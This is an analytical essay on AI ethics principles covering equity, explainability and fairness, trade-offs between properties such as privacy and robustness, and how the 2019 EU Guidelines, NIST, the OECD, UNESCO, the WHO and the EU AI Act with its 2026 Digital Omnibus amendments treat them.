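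The researchers had records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically selected patients for the scheme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. Its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, the next year's care cost an average of $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

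But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure. The scores didn't reflect this because black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including discrimination, mistrust, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance.

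Suppose two patients have four chronic conditions each. The white patient's care will cost $12,000 next year, and the black patient's will cost $10,199, if the gap between them is average. If the cut-off is a predicted cost of $11,000, only the white patient gets a nurse. The software applies one rule to both patients and predicts both costs correctly, but it fails the test of horizontal equity because two people with the same need receive different care.

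The researchers then trained three new programs on the hospital's data. All three left out race and differed only in what they learned to predict. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3%.

| What the program predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
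| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients, to 26.7%. The paper's abstract reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation that replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy. A hospital could not select patients this way, because it would have to predict the illnesses that the simulation used. The simulation also never gave a place to a sick white patient below the cut-off, whereas a ranking by need would. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

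The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Describing all this as bias from a poor proxy still depends on a judgement about equity, because cost is a poor proxy only if the places should go to the people who need them most. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would have had good reason to keep the cost predictor. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, since the records contain only diagnosed illnesses.

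### Closing a gap by making people worse off

Suppose a program finds 90% of skin cancers in patients with light skin and 70% in patients with dark skin. Its developer could close the gap by making the program worse for light-skinned patients until it found 70% in both groups. The program would then miss 200 more of every 1,000 cancers in light-skinned patients, and patients with dark skin would gain nothing.

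The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases of this kind to raise the levelling-down objection. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say that degrading the program is an improvement in at least one respect, which is hard to believe when it helps nobody. The objection applies to an organisation that defines equity as the absence of gaps and checks only whether detection rates are equal. It does not affect equity defined as meeting needs, because the degraded program meets nobody's needs better.

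Training on extra images of dark skin may raise the lower detection rate without reducing the higher one, but sometimes improving detection for one group worsens it for another. Suppose retraining raises detection in dark skin from 70% to 74% but lowers it in light skin from 90% to 85%, and a clinic sees 100 dark-skinned and 900 light-skinned patients with cancer. The new version finds 4 more cancers in the smaller group and misses 45 more in the larger one. To prefer it, even someone who gives priority to the worse-off group would have to count finding a cancer in that group as more than eleven times as important as finding one in the other. The clinic would do better to keep both versions and use each on the group it suits, though this would mean treating patients differently according to their skin colour.

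Changing the care-management software to predict illness instead of cost would shift 126 of every 1,000 places from white patients to black patients. Some white patients would lose a place, but the places would go to people with more predicted illness, so the change was not levelling down.

### Using a protected characteristic to help

Leaving race out of the care-management software did not make it equitable. In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain that this approach often fails because the remaining data can still reflect past discrimination, as when a parole program counts previous offences that partly result from biased policing.

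The least controversial use of a protected characteristic is to measure gaps between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare black and white patients only because the hospital had recorded their race. Using race in the decision itself is harder to defend. Suppose the hospital had kept the cost predictor and added $1,801 to every black patient's predicted cost. This might be about right on average, but it would favour a wealthy black patient who already gets all the care she needs and do nothing for a poor white patient who misses appointments because he cannot leave work. Predicting illness directly can help anyone whose costs understate their needs. The skin-cancer clinic has a better reason to use skin colour, because skin colour affects how a tumour looks in the image.

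European law allows some preferential treatment, known as positive action. The two equality directives of 2000 let member states adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. They do not require states to adopt them, so a company has to check what its national law permits.

The main judgments of the Court of Justice on positive action concern women and jobs:

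- In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed an individual man's circumstances to tip the balance in his favour.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

A recruitment program that adds points to every woman's score would probably fail these tests, because it could put a woman ahead of a better-qualified man without anyone considering his circumstances. An employer would be more likely to pass them if it used sex only to choose between equally qualified candidates and had a person review each case.

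EU employment law goes further for disability and requires different treatment. An employer must make reasonable accommodation for a disabled person unless the burden would be disproportionate. If an online test times out before a candidate with a motor impairment can finish, the employer may have to allow more time.

The GDPR adds another limit by prohibiting the processing of data about ethnicity, religion or health unless an exception applies. The AI Act lets developers use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. This exception does not allow an employer to favour candidates because of their ethnicity.

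### The American dispute over the word

The word "equity" has become a political issue in the United States. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, along with references to misinformation and climate change. The plan's stated aim is for the government to buy AI that reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

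More than a year later, in August 2026, the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still described the revision as in progress. The 2023 text on the page still warned of "inequitable outcomes" and called for technology that is "equitable and accountable".

NIST had already dropped the word "equity" from another document, its guidelines on verifying people's identity. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that the first two drafts used the word more than 30 times and the final version doesn't use it. The previous edition, from 2017, didn't use it either.

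Removing the word "equity" need not change what developers have to do. Someone who opposes diversity programmes can still object that the care-management software gave equally sick patients unequal help. People disagree more sharply in politics about measures that favour a group because of its past disadvantages, and those measures are hard to defend without some idea of equity. The greater practical danger is that organisations will stop comparing results by race. Nobody could then find a gap like the one in the care-management software.

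### A requirement on systems or a goal of policy?

The best argument for requiring equity of an AI system is that the people who act on its output may not correct its faults. Doctors at the hospital could choose whom to enrol from the patients the software referred to them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference between the doctors' choices and random ones could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the gap, if any, while a change in what the software predicted made a large difference.

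However, a developer controls only a small part of what makes people unequal. Better software can assign a nurse to a sick patient, but it does not bring a clinic closer or give the patient time off work. Kusner and Loftus warn against relying on an algorithm when ethnicity influences nearly all the information about a person, because the algorithm may cover up a system that needs fundamental change. Equity also requires someone to decide whose needs count and how much others should give up to meet them. A software company has no mandate to make those choices for the public, so UNESCO has good reason to address its call for equity to governments.

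These objections are strongest against a general duty to make society more equal. They are much weaker against requiring developers to state which need a system should serve and to test whether people with the same need get the same result, regardless of group. The care-management software would have failed that test, and the manufacturer could have found this out without first deciding what society owes to people it has disadvantaged.

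## Whether satisfying one principle brings the others

The manufacturer of the care-management software could have explained any of its scores by saying how expensive the patient's care would probably be the next year. That explanation would have been true and easy to follow, but black patients would still have received less help than equally sick white patients. At best, it might have led a doctor to ask why the software predicted cost instead of illness. People who expect explanations to make AI fairer assume that someone will ask that question and act on the answer.

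### Do explanations make decisions fairer?

Many researchers and policymakers expect that satisfying one principle brings the others. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also addressed fairness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, lists fairness as a benefit of these methods because they can uncover bias. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explainability "strongly supports" fairness.

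In one example from that review, researchers used a tool called LIME to examine programs that predicted whether juveniles would reoffend. LIME imitates a complicated model around a single case with a simple model whose weights people can read. The researchers found that the programs relied largely on facts a young person cannot change. A developer still had to decide whether relying on those facts was unfair and, if so, change the programs.

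Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined claims of this kind in 175 articles. They kept 122 of the 1,003 records from a database search in September 2022 and found the other articles by following references. They sorted the claims into seven types. The table gives an objection to each type, based on their criticisms.

| Explanations are supposed to | Objection |
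|---|---|
| Make a system fair in a general sense | A system can be completely open and still be unfair |
| Show whether it passes a statistical test of fairness | A program can give race no weight and still produce unequal results |
| Show where unfairness comes from | The analyst first has to assume a definition of discrimination |
| Help developers reduce unfairness | Removing race can make predictions worse for a minority |
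| Help people judge whether a system is fair | An organisation can choose a misleading explanation |
| Make people feel that a system is fair | People may feel this about an unfair system |
| Let users apply their own idea of fairness | Common tools do not reliably show users which decisions to change |

The second claim is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose that 80% of ethnic group A and 20% of ethnic group B live in the north of a city. One bank uses a program that ignores ethnicity and lends only to people in the north, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. Another bank lends to the 60% of each group with the highest incomes, which requires a lower minimum income for group B. A tool that measures how much weight a program gives each fact would show no weight for ethnicity in the first program and some in the second. An auditor who relied only on that tool would clear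 the first bank and question the second, although only the second approves both groups at the same rate. The weight given to ethnicity still matters, because the second program may well be direct discrimination under EU law, but it does not show whether approval rates are equal.

An organisation can also deliberately make an unfair system look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Deck and colleagues describe how Dimanov and others altered models so that explanation tools reported less reliance on a sensitive characteristic while the results for different groups became more unequal. Another study they cite proves that a person cannot detect this kind of manipulation from a single explanation given by a remote system. The surname test on a loan application avoids part of the problem, because the tester changes the input and observes the decision itself.

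People's sense of fairness is also a poor check on whether a system is fair. In one experiment that Deck and colleagues cite, explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. In another, people judged fairness mostly by whether the outcome favoured them. There is some evidence that explanations make people feel better informed, but findings on whether people then consider the process or the outcome fairer are mostly inconclusive. A bank that wants fewer complaints may be satisfied if customers feel fairly treated, but a regulator should want people to consider a system fair only when it is.

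Explanations can be unfair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that earlier surveys wrongly reduced this problem to unfair outcomes or poor explanations. Suppose a bank approves two groups at the same rate and makes equally few mistakes in each, but its refusal letters give the true reason 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Applicants in the second group will more often appeal on the wrong grounds.

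The 2019 Guidelines present explanations as useful mainly for contesting decisions, which is a weaker claim than much of this literature makes. An organisation that has met the transparency requirement still has to check fairness separately.

### An experiment on parole decisions

A recent experiment seems to show a direct benefit. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. They recruited equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. They took the criminal histories in the profiles from the COMPAS data and copied each one so that it appeared with both sexes and both races. Half of the candidates in each group had reoffended.

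Every participant worked under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, which group it disadvantaged and which facts contributed to the bias. For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between groups of candidates, ignoring its direction. The chance row below is a calculation for someone who is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's sex or race.

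| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap between male and female candidates | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average gap between black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
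| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced bias compared with people deciding alone. However, the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, and a gap based on few decisions is mostly luck. One extra mistake shifts the gap by 25 points when there are four candidates from each group, but by only about 6 when there are sixteen. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the different numbers. Even so, the measured gaps fall almost exactly as they would if no participant had any bias in any condition, so the charts can explain very little of the decrease.

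They also found that participants' denials became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% when they had the chart. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time must also have been right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is therefore hard to reconcile with 60% correct decisions, unless the calculation gave people who denied nobody a score of zero. Such people would be rarer among those who made 32 decisions than among those who made 8.

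Even a real improvement would not have shown that explanations help people notice unfair advice. The AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts, so a chart contained no information about the recommendation next to it. At most, it could remind people to be careful. A better experiment would give everyone the same number of decisions, use a model with a known bias, and count how often people corrected the biased recommendations and kept the sound ones.

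### When improving one property damages another

Explanations may not make a system fairer, and some techniques improve one property while damaging another. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) looks for such damage between fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are), and finds problems in all ten pairs.

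Cresswell leaves aside cases in which one property helps another, so the paper is good evidence that conflicts are possible but weaker evidence that they are common. Cresswell argues that conflicts must be pervasive, because they turned up in every pair of properties even though the paper considered only one main technique per property. But anyone who searches a large literature for harmful effects will probably find some.

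**Fairness and robustness.** A model is robust against attack if small changes to its input do not change its answer. Correcting unfairness can make a model less robust. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 500, and creditworthy applicants typically score 560 in a large group and 490 in a small one. After the bank retrains its model to correct this, they typically score 530 and 510. Typical creditworthy applicants in both groups now get loans, but their scores are closer to the cut-off on average. Someone who can lower a score by 20 points through small changes to the data could get those in the small group refused again.

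The main defence against such attacks can harm fairness. In adversarial training, a developer finds the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered example. Suppose a model turns each photo of a skin spot into a number, and harmless moles and melanomas are 10 units apart on light skin but only 4 apart on dark skin. Without attacks, the model can separate them in both groups. If an attack can shift a photo's number by up to 3 units, the model can reliably separate them only when they are more than 6 apart, because a mole and a melanoma can each move 3 units towards the other. They are that far apart on light skin but not on dark skin, where adversarial training may make the model worse at classifying even unaltered photos.

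**Privacy and fairness.** The standard way of protecting training data has a similar effect for a different reason. During ordinary training, each person's record pulls the model towards a better prediction for that person, and the pull (called a gradient) is usually stronger when the current prediction is worse. To stop the model from memorising individuals, a method called DPSGD caps every pull g at a maximum strength C and then adds random noise:

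capped pull = g × min(1, C / strength of g).

Suppose 90 people from a majority each have an influence of 1 on a model, and 10 people from a minority, for whom the model works badly, each have an influence of 6. The minority supplies 60 of the total influence of 150, or 40%. If each person's influence is capped at 1, the minority supplies 10 of 100, or 10%. The cap applies to everyone equally, but it removes most of the influence that would have corrected the model's predictions for the minority.

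Robustness and explainability sometimes improve together. Adversarial training often leads image models to learn features that people find easier to interpret, but with other kinds of data it can make explanations less faithful to the model. Explanations can also be fragile even when decisions are robust. For example, an attacker can alter a refused application so that it is still refused but the stated reason changes from debt to job history. A test that checks only whether the decision stays the same would miss this.

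These conflicts mostly arise from particular techniques, so a developer can sometimes avoid them. For example, a better camera might make moles and melanomas look less alike, while collecting more photos of dark skin won't. The conflict between fairness and privacy is harder to avoid completely, because comparing results by ethnicity usually requires records of people's ethnicity.

### Accuracy and explainability

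The most familiar conflict is between accuracy and explainability. The 2019 Guidelines warn that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and vice versa. The usual reasoning is that people can read a short list of rules or a simple formula, but a model with millions of parameters can represent patterns too complex for either.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of this view. In 2019 she argued for using models that people can read directly instead of adding explanations to black boxes afterwards. According to Deck and colleagues, she objects that such explanations are unfaithful to the original model and reveal little about how it reaches decisions.

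For example, suppose a bank uses a complicated credit model that makes the right decision about 920 of 1,000 applicants, and explains those decisions with a simple model that agrees with it about 900. For the other 100 applicants, the explanation supports the opposite of what the bank decided. If the simple model is right about 910 applicants, the bank could use it alone. It would make ten more mistakes per thousand applicants, but every explanation would describe the actual decision.

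Adding an explanation to a black box does not reduce its accuracy, because the model stays the same, but the explanation may be wrong. A readable model avoids that problem but may be less accurate. Rudin's argument is weaker against tools like LIME, which build a new simple model for each case, because none of those models could make decisions for everyone.

How much accuracy a model loses by being readable depends on the data. The readable pneumonia model was as accurate as a random forest, but it used hospital records with a limited number of meaningful entries. We can't expect the same result for photographs or long documents, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Anyone who claims that a particular system has to be opaque should have to show how well the best readable alternative performs on the same task.

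Accuracy also depends on how people use the system. Daish and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice but did not make them more accurate. If plausible explanations lead doctors to follow wrong advice more often, a hospital's decisions can become less accurate even though the model hasn't changed.

### How the 2019 Guidelines handle conflicts

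The Expert Group expected its principles to conflict. Its example is predictive policing, which may prevent harm by reducing crime but involves surveillance that restricts liberty. The 2019 Guidelines do not rank the principles. They ask developers and users to settle such conflicts by reasoning from evidence, not intuition. They add that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals.

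The accountability requirement sets out a procedure for this. The organisation identifies the interests and values at stake, evaluates the risk each option poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and documents its choice. It must then keep reviewing whether the choice is still appropriate.

Suppose adversarial training reduces successful attacks on the skin program from 30% to 5% but lowers its detection of cancer on dark skin from 86% to 78%. If a clinic's own staff take the photos and nobody else can alter them, an attack is unlikely, and the clinic has good reason to skip the training. If an insurer can edit the photos before the program reads them, the threat is more serious, and the clinic should look for another defence, such as having its own staff send the original photos, before it accepts missing eight more of every hundred cancers on dark skin.

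The procedure depends on someone measuring both effects. Cresswell addresses this by advising practitioners to rank the relevant properties with the people affected before building the system, set a measure for each, and repeat all the measurements after every change. Ranking in advance also makes it harder for a company to claim, after seeing the results, that the property that got worse never mattered much to it. But neither text requires an outsider to approve the trade-off.

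The procedure does not apply to rights that nobody may trade off, such as human dignity. Suppose a care home wants to film residents in the shower so that a program can detect falls. If this violates their dignity, the home can't justify it by pointing to the hip fractures it would prevent. The guidelines rule out only that form of the system, so the home could still use a floor sensor. This limit settles few everyday disputes because most involve interests that the law allows people to balance, such as privacy and security.

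### What conflicts reveal about the principles

A single real case in which improving one property makes another worse is enough to show that the two differ. Capping the influence of individual records can improve privacy but worsen fairness, and adversarial training can improve robustness but worsen fairness. The care-management software shows that explainability and fairness also differ, because an accurate explanation of its scores would have left the unequal treatment in place. Explanations that hide discrimination are a weaker example. They can make a system seem more explainable without making it fairer, but a critic could reply that a misleading explanation does not make a system explainable at all.

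Even when two principles don't conflict, satisfying one doesn't necessarily satisfy the other. Robustness and interpretability often improve together in image models, but a developer tests robustness by attacking the model and interpretability by asking people what they understand.

Two properties may conflict and still matter for the same moral reason. If a screening program flags fewer women, it may cause fewer unnecessary biopsies but miss more cancers. A hospital has to measure these outcomes separately, but it wants to reduce both because both harm patients. Equal error rates and equal predictive value can also conflict, yet few people would make each measure of fairness a separate ethical principle. Conflicts are therefore good evidence about what an organisation has to measure separately, but they cannot determine how many principles a guideline should list.

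## How other guidance and EU law draw the lines

Documents that cover similar topics group them under anywhere from five to ten headings. The 2019 Guidelines have seven requirements, and NIST has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. UNESCO lists ten principles, the World Health Organization (WHO) six and the OECD five. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has seven principles and binds the states that ratify it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

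The table shows where each document puts the seven ideas.

| Document | Safety | Efficacy | Explicability | Accountability | Bias, fairness and equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Guidelines | With technical robustness | No heading | Explainability inside transparency | Alone | Unfair bias inside diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; no heading for equity |
| NIST | Alone | As validity, with reliability | Explainability with interpretability | With transparency | Fairness with the management of harmful bias; equity inside |
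| OECD (2024) | With robustness and security | No heading | Transparency with explainability | Alone, but includes risks of harmful bias | Fairness with the rule of law, human rights and privacy |
| UNESCO | With security | No heading | Transparency with explainability | With responsibility | Fairness with non-discrimination; bias and equity inside |
| WHO | With well-being and the public interest | Inside the same principle as safety | Transparency, explainability and intelligibility | With responsibility | Equity with inclusiveness; bias inside |
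| Council of Europe | In "safe innovation" | No heading; reliability is closest | Transparency with oversight | With responsibility | Equality with non-discrimination; fair and equitable outcomes inside |

NIST is the only one of the six to pair transparency with accountability. The pairing makes some sense because a bank's compliance department can disclose facts and answer for them without examining how the program works, while explaining an output usually takes an engineer. NIST also arranges its headings in a diagram, with validity and reliability as the base and accountability and transparency as a column beside all the others. Under this scheme, a credit program that cannot predict defaults fails whether or not it is fair.

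Only NIST and the WHO clearly include efficacy. The WHO asks developers to meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy. UNESCO comes close with its principle of proportionality, which calls for methods with a rigorous scientific basis. This requirement would rule out a program that claims to detect criminals from the shape of their faces, even if it treated different groups fairly.

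The OECD's 2019 text put traceability and risk management, including the risk of bias, under robustness, security and safety. Its 2024 revision moved them to accountability. A company that had filed its bias tests under safety would now file them under accountability, but it would not have to run different tests.

### What reviews of guidelines found

In the best-known review of AI guidelines, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena analysed 84 documents and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

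There was much less agreement on what these words required. Under justice and fairness, some documents called for preventing bias, others for a way to appeal decisions, and others for fair access to AI and its benefits. Under responsibility, they named different parties, including developers, designers and institutions, and differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

Even the agreement on words partly results from how the reviewers sorted them. Jobin and her co-authors grouped explainability, interpretability, disclosure and communication under transparency, and equity, bias, accessibility and redress under justice and fairness. If one guideline recommends that companies publish their data sources and another recommends that doctors explain a diagnosis, both count towards the 73 for transparency, though they have no recommendation in common.

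A larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, covered 200 documents and found 17 principles. The five most common were similar to those of 2019, and transparency again came first, appearing in more than 80% of the documents. But the categories had different boundaries. Corrêa and colleagues combined accountability with liability, which the OECD keeps separate, and grouped auditability with transparency, while the Expert Group puts it under accountability.

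Neither review shows worldwide agreement, because most of the documents came from Europe and North America, where organisations read and copy each other's lists.

### From the seven requirements to the AI Act

According to recital 7 of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 Guidelines into account. Recital 27 restates the Guidelines' seven requirements, "without prejudice to" the binding rules. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so a company cannot be fined for ignoring recital 27.

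The binding list is shorter. *Recital 66* summarises it as risk management, data quality, technical documentation and record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. Four of the seven requirements are recognisable in this list (oversight, robustness and safety, data governance, and transparency), but fairness, accountability and societal well-being are missing.

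These rules apply only to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or are regulated products themselves. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The Act divides duties mainly between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. In the loan example, the software company would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer, unless the bank had built the program.

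| Idea | Main provisions | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk management (Article 9); robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Provider |
| Efficacy | None; accuracy (Article 15) is closest | Provider |
| Explicability | Information for deployers (Article 13) | Provider |
| | Explanation for the affected person (Article 86) | Deployer |
| Accountability | Accountability framework (Article 17) | Provider |
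| Bias | Examination of data (Article 10); feedback loops (Article 15) | Provider |
| Fairness | None; impact assessment (Article 27) is closest | Some deployers |
| Equity | None; accessibility for disabled people (Article 16) is closest | Provider |

Providers and deployers share the duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also mentions "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is a different problem from bias in the machine's output.

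### Bias in the data and bias in operation

Article 10, as the European Commission publishes it with the 2026 amendments, requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and take measures against them. It covers only biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A skin-cancer program that works badly on dark skin could do all three, so the provider does not have to classify the problem as one of safety or fairness.

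Providers must also examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the maker of the American care-management software would have had to examine its use of cost as a measure of need, and an auditor could at least have questioned its reasoning. The data must also suit the place where people will use the system.

Article 15 covers a different kind of bias under robustness: feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent in both the north and the south of a city. In one year, inspectors check 800 claims in the north and 200 in the south, and find 40 and 10 frauds. A program that divides next year's inspections by the number of frauds found will assign 80% of them to the north again, and the new data will seem to confirm that split. A program that used frauds per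 inspection would calculate 5% in both places and divide the inspections equally.

The provider of a system that keeps learning after its release must reduce this risk as far as possible. The Act therefore separates bias in the data from bias in how the system behaves over time. Both could harm the same person in the north of the city, but an auditor would find the first by inspecting a dataset and would have to follow the system for a year or more to find the second.

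### Transparency for the bank, an explanation for the customer

Article 13 requires transparency towards deployers, not the public. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Where appropriate, the instructions also state how well the system performs for particular groups.

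Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a system listed in Annex III can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water supply, are exempt.

The two articles do not fully match, because Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable". A bank could therefore buy a program that cannot explain individual scores, and then have to explain a refusal to a customer. The bank could say that a score below 500 led to the refusal, but it is doubtful that this would cover the main elements of the decision. A careful bank would ask whether the program can explain individual scores before buying it.

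Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR and may have a limited practical impact for that reason. But it does reach some decisions that the GDPR right, with its limit to fully automated decisions, might miss, such as one by a loan officer who considers a score along with other evidence. (If the officer draws heavily on the score, the GDPR may apply after all, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing such a score can itself count as an automated decision.)

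Some transparency duties also apply outside the high-risk category, but they require disclosure rather than explanation. Article 50, which the European Commission lists as applicable since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and to add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes.

### Safety components and performance

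The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the Act's line between safety and performance more explicit in July 2026 by amending the definition of a safety component. This definition helps determine whether a system in a regulated product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation do not count.

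Systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are an exception. For example, a program that schedules a lift to save electricity normally concerns performance, but if a fault in it could open the doors between floors, it is a safety component regardless of what its maker intended.

The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products such as medical devices, where the product's own rules protect people at least as well. Any duty to show clinical benefit still comes from those rules, not the Act.

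### Accountability without an article, and fairness without one

The word "accountability" appears in the Act's requirements mainly as part of a provider's quality management system. According to the European Commission, this system should include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. On its own, this framework only divides responsibilities within a company.

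However, the rest of the Act supplies much of what the accountability requirement in the 2019 Guidelines lacked. Each country's market surveillance authority serves as an outside forum and can demand documents from providers and deployers. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents too, though under the Omnibus they must ask the market surveillance authority first. Member states set the penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Act has no article on accountability, but it creates what Bovens calls an actor, a forum and possible consequences.

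The EU AI Act scatters fairness across the examination of data, the right to an explanation and the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover must carry out this assessment. They must identify who could be harmed and what they will do if the harm occurs, then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

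The health insurer's higher premiums for smokers fall hardest on the worst-off, even if its program has representative data, accurate predictions, clear instructions and a well-trained supervisor. The insurer would have to consider in its assessment how the premiums affect poor smokers, but no article of the Act requires the premiums to be just. The smokers could ask for an explanation and complain to the authority, but the Act gives them no right to a new decision or to compensation, the redress that the 2019 Guidelines call for.

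There is a reasonable case for leaving fair outcomes out of a law on products, but it does not extend to procedural fairness. An inspector can check whether a provider examined its data, but not whether a distribution of insurance premiums is just, and discrimination law already prohibits some of the worst outcomes. But an inspector could easily check whether an insurer has an appeals procedure and responds to appeals.

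Researchers who summarise the Act tend to reintroduce fairness, although the Act has no article on it. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of 58 articles, derives four principles for designing systems that comply with the Act: transparency, fairness, automation level and protection. Anyone who used that list as a guide to the law could overlook the Act's binding accountability framework.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

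The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

As of December 2026, Articles 9 to 15, 17, 26 and 27 are law, but nobody has to comply with them yet. Article 50 does apply, and providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks it requires.

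The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A customer who asked a bank for an explanation under Article 86 today would probably hear that the program is not legally high-risk yet. Until those rules apply, the GDPR right is a safer basis for the request.

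The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the new dates unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, selling a single unit before those dates is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore still sell the same model to private employers in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Few providers leave a model untouched for years, so the effect of the exemption will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

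### Sensitive data for detecting bias

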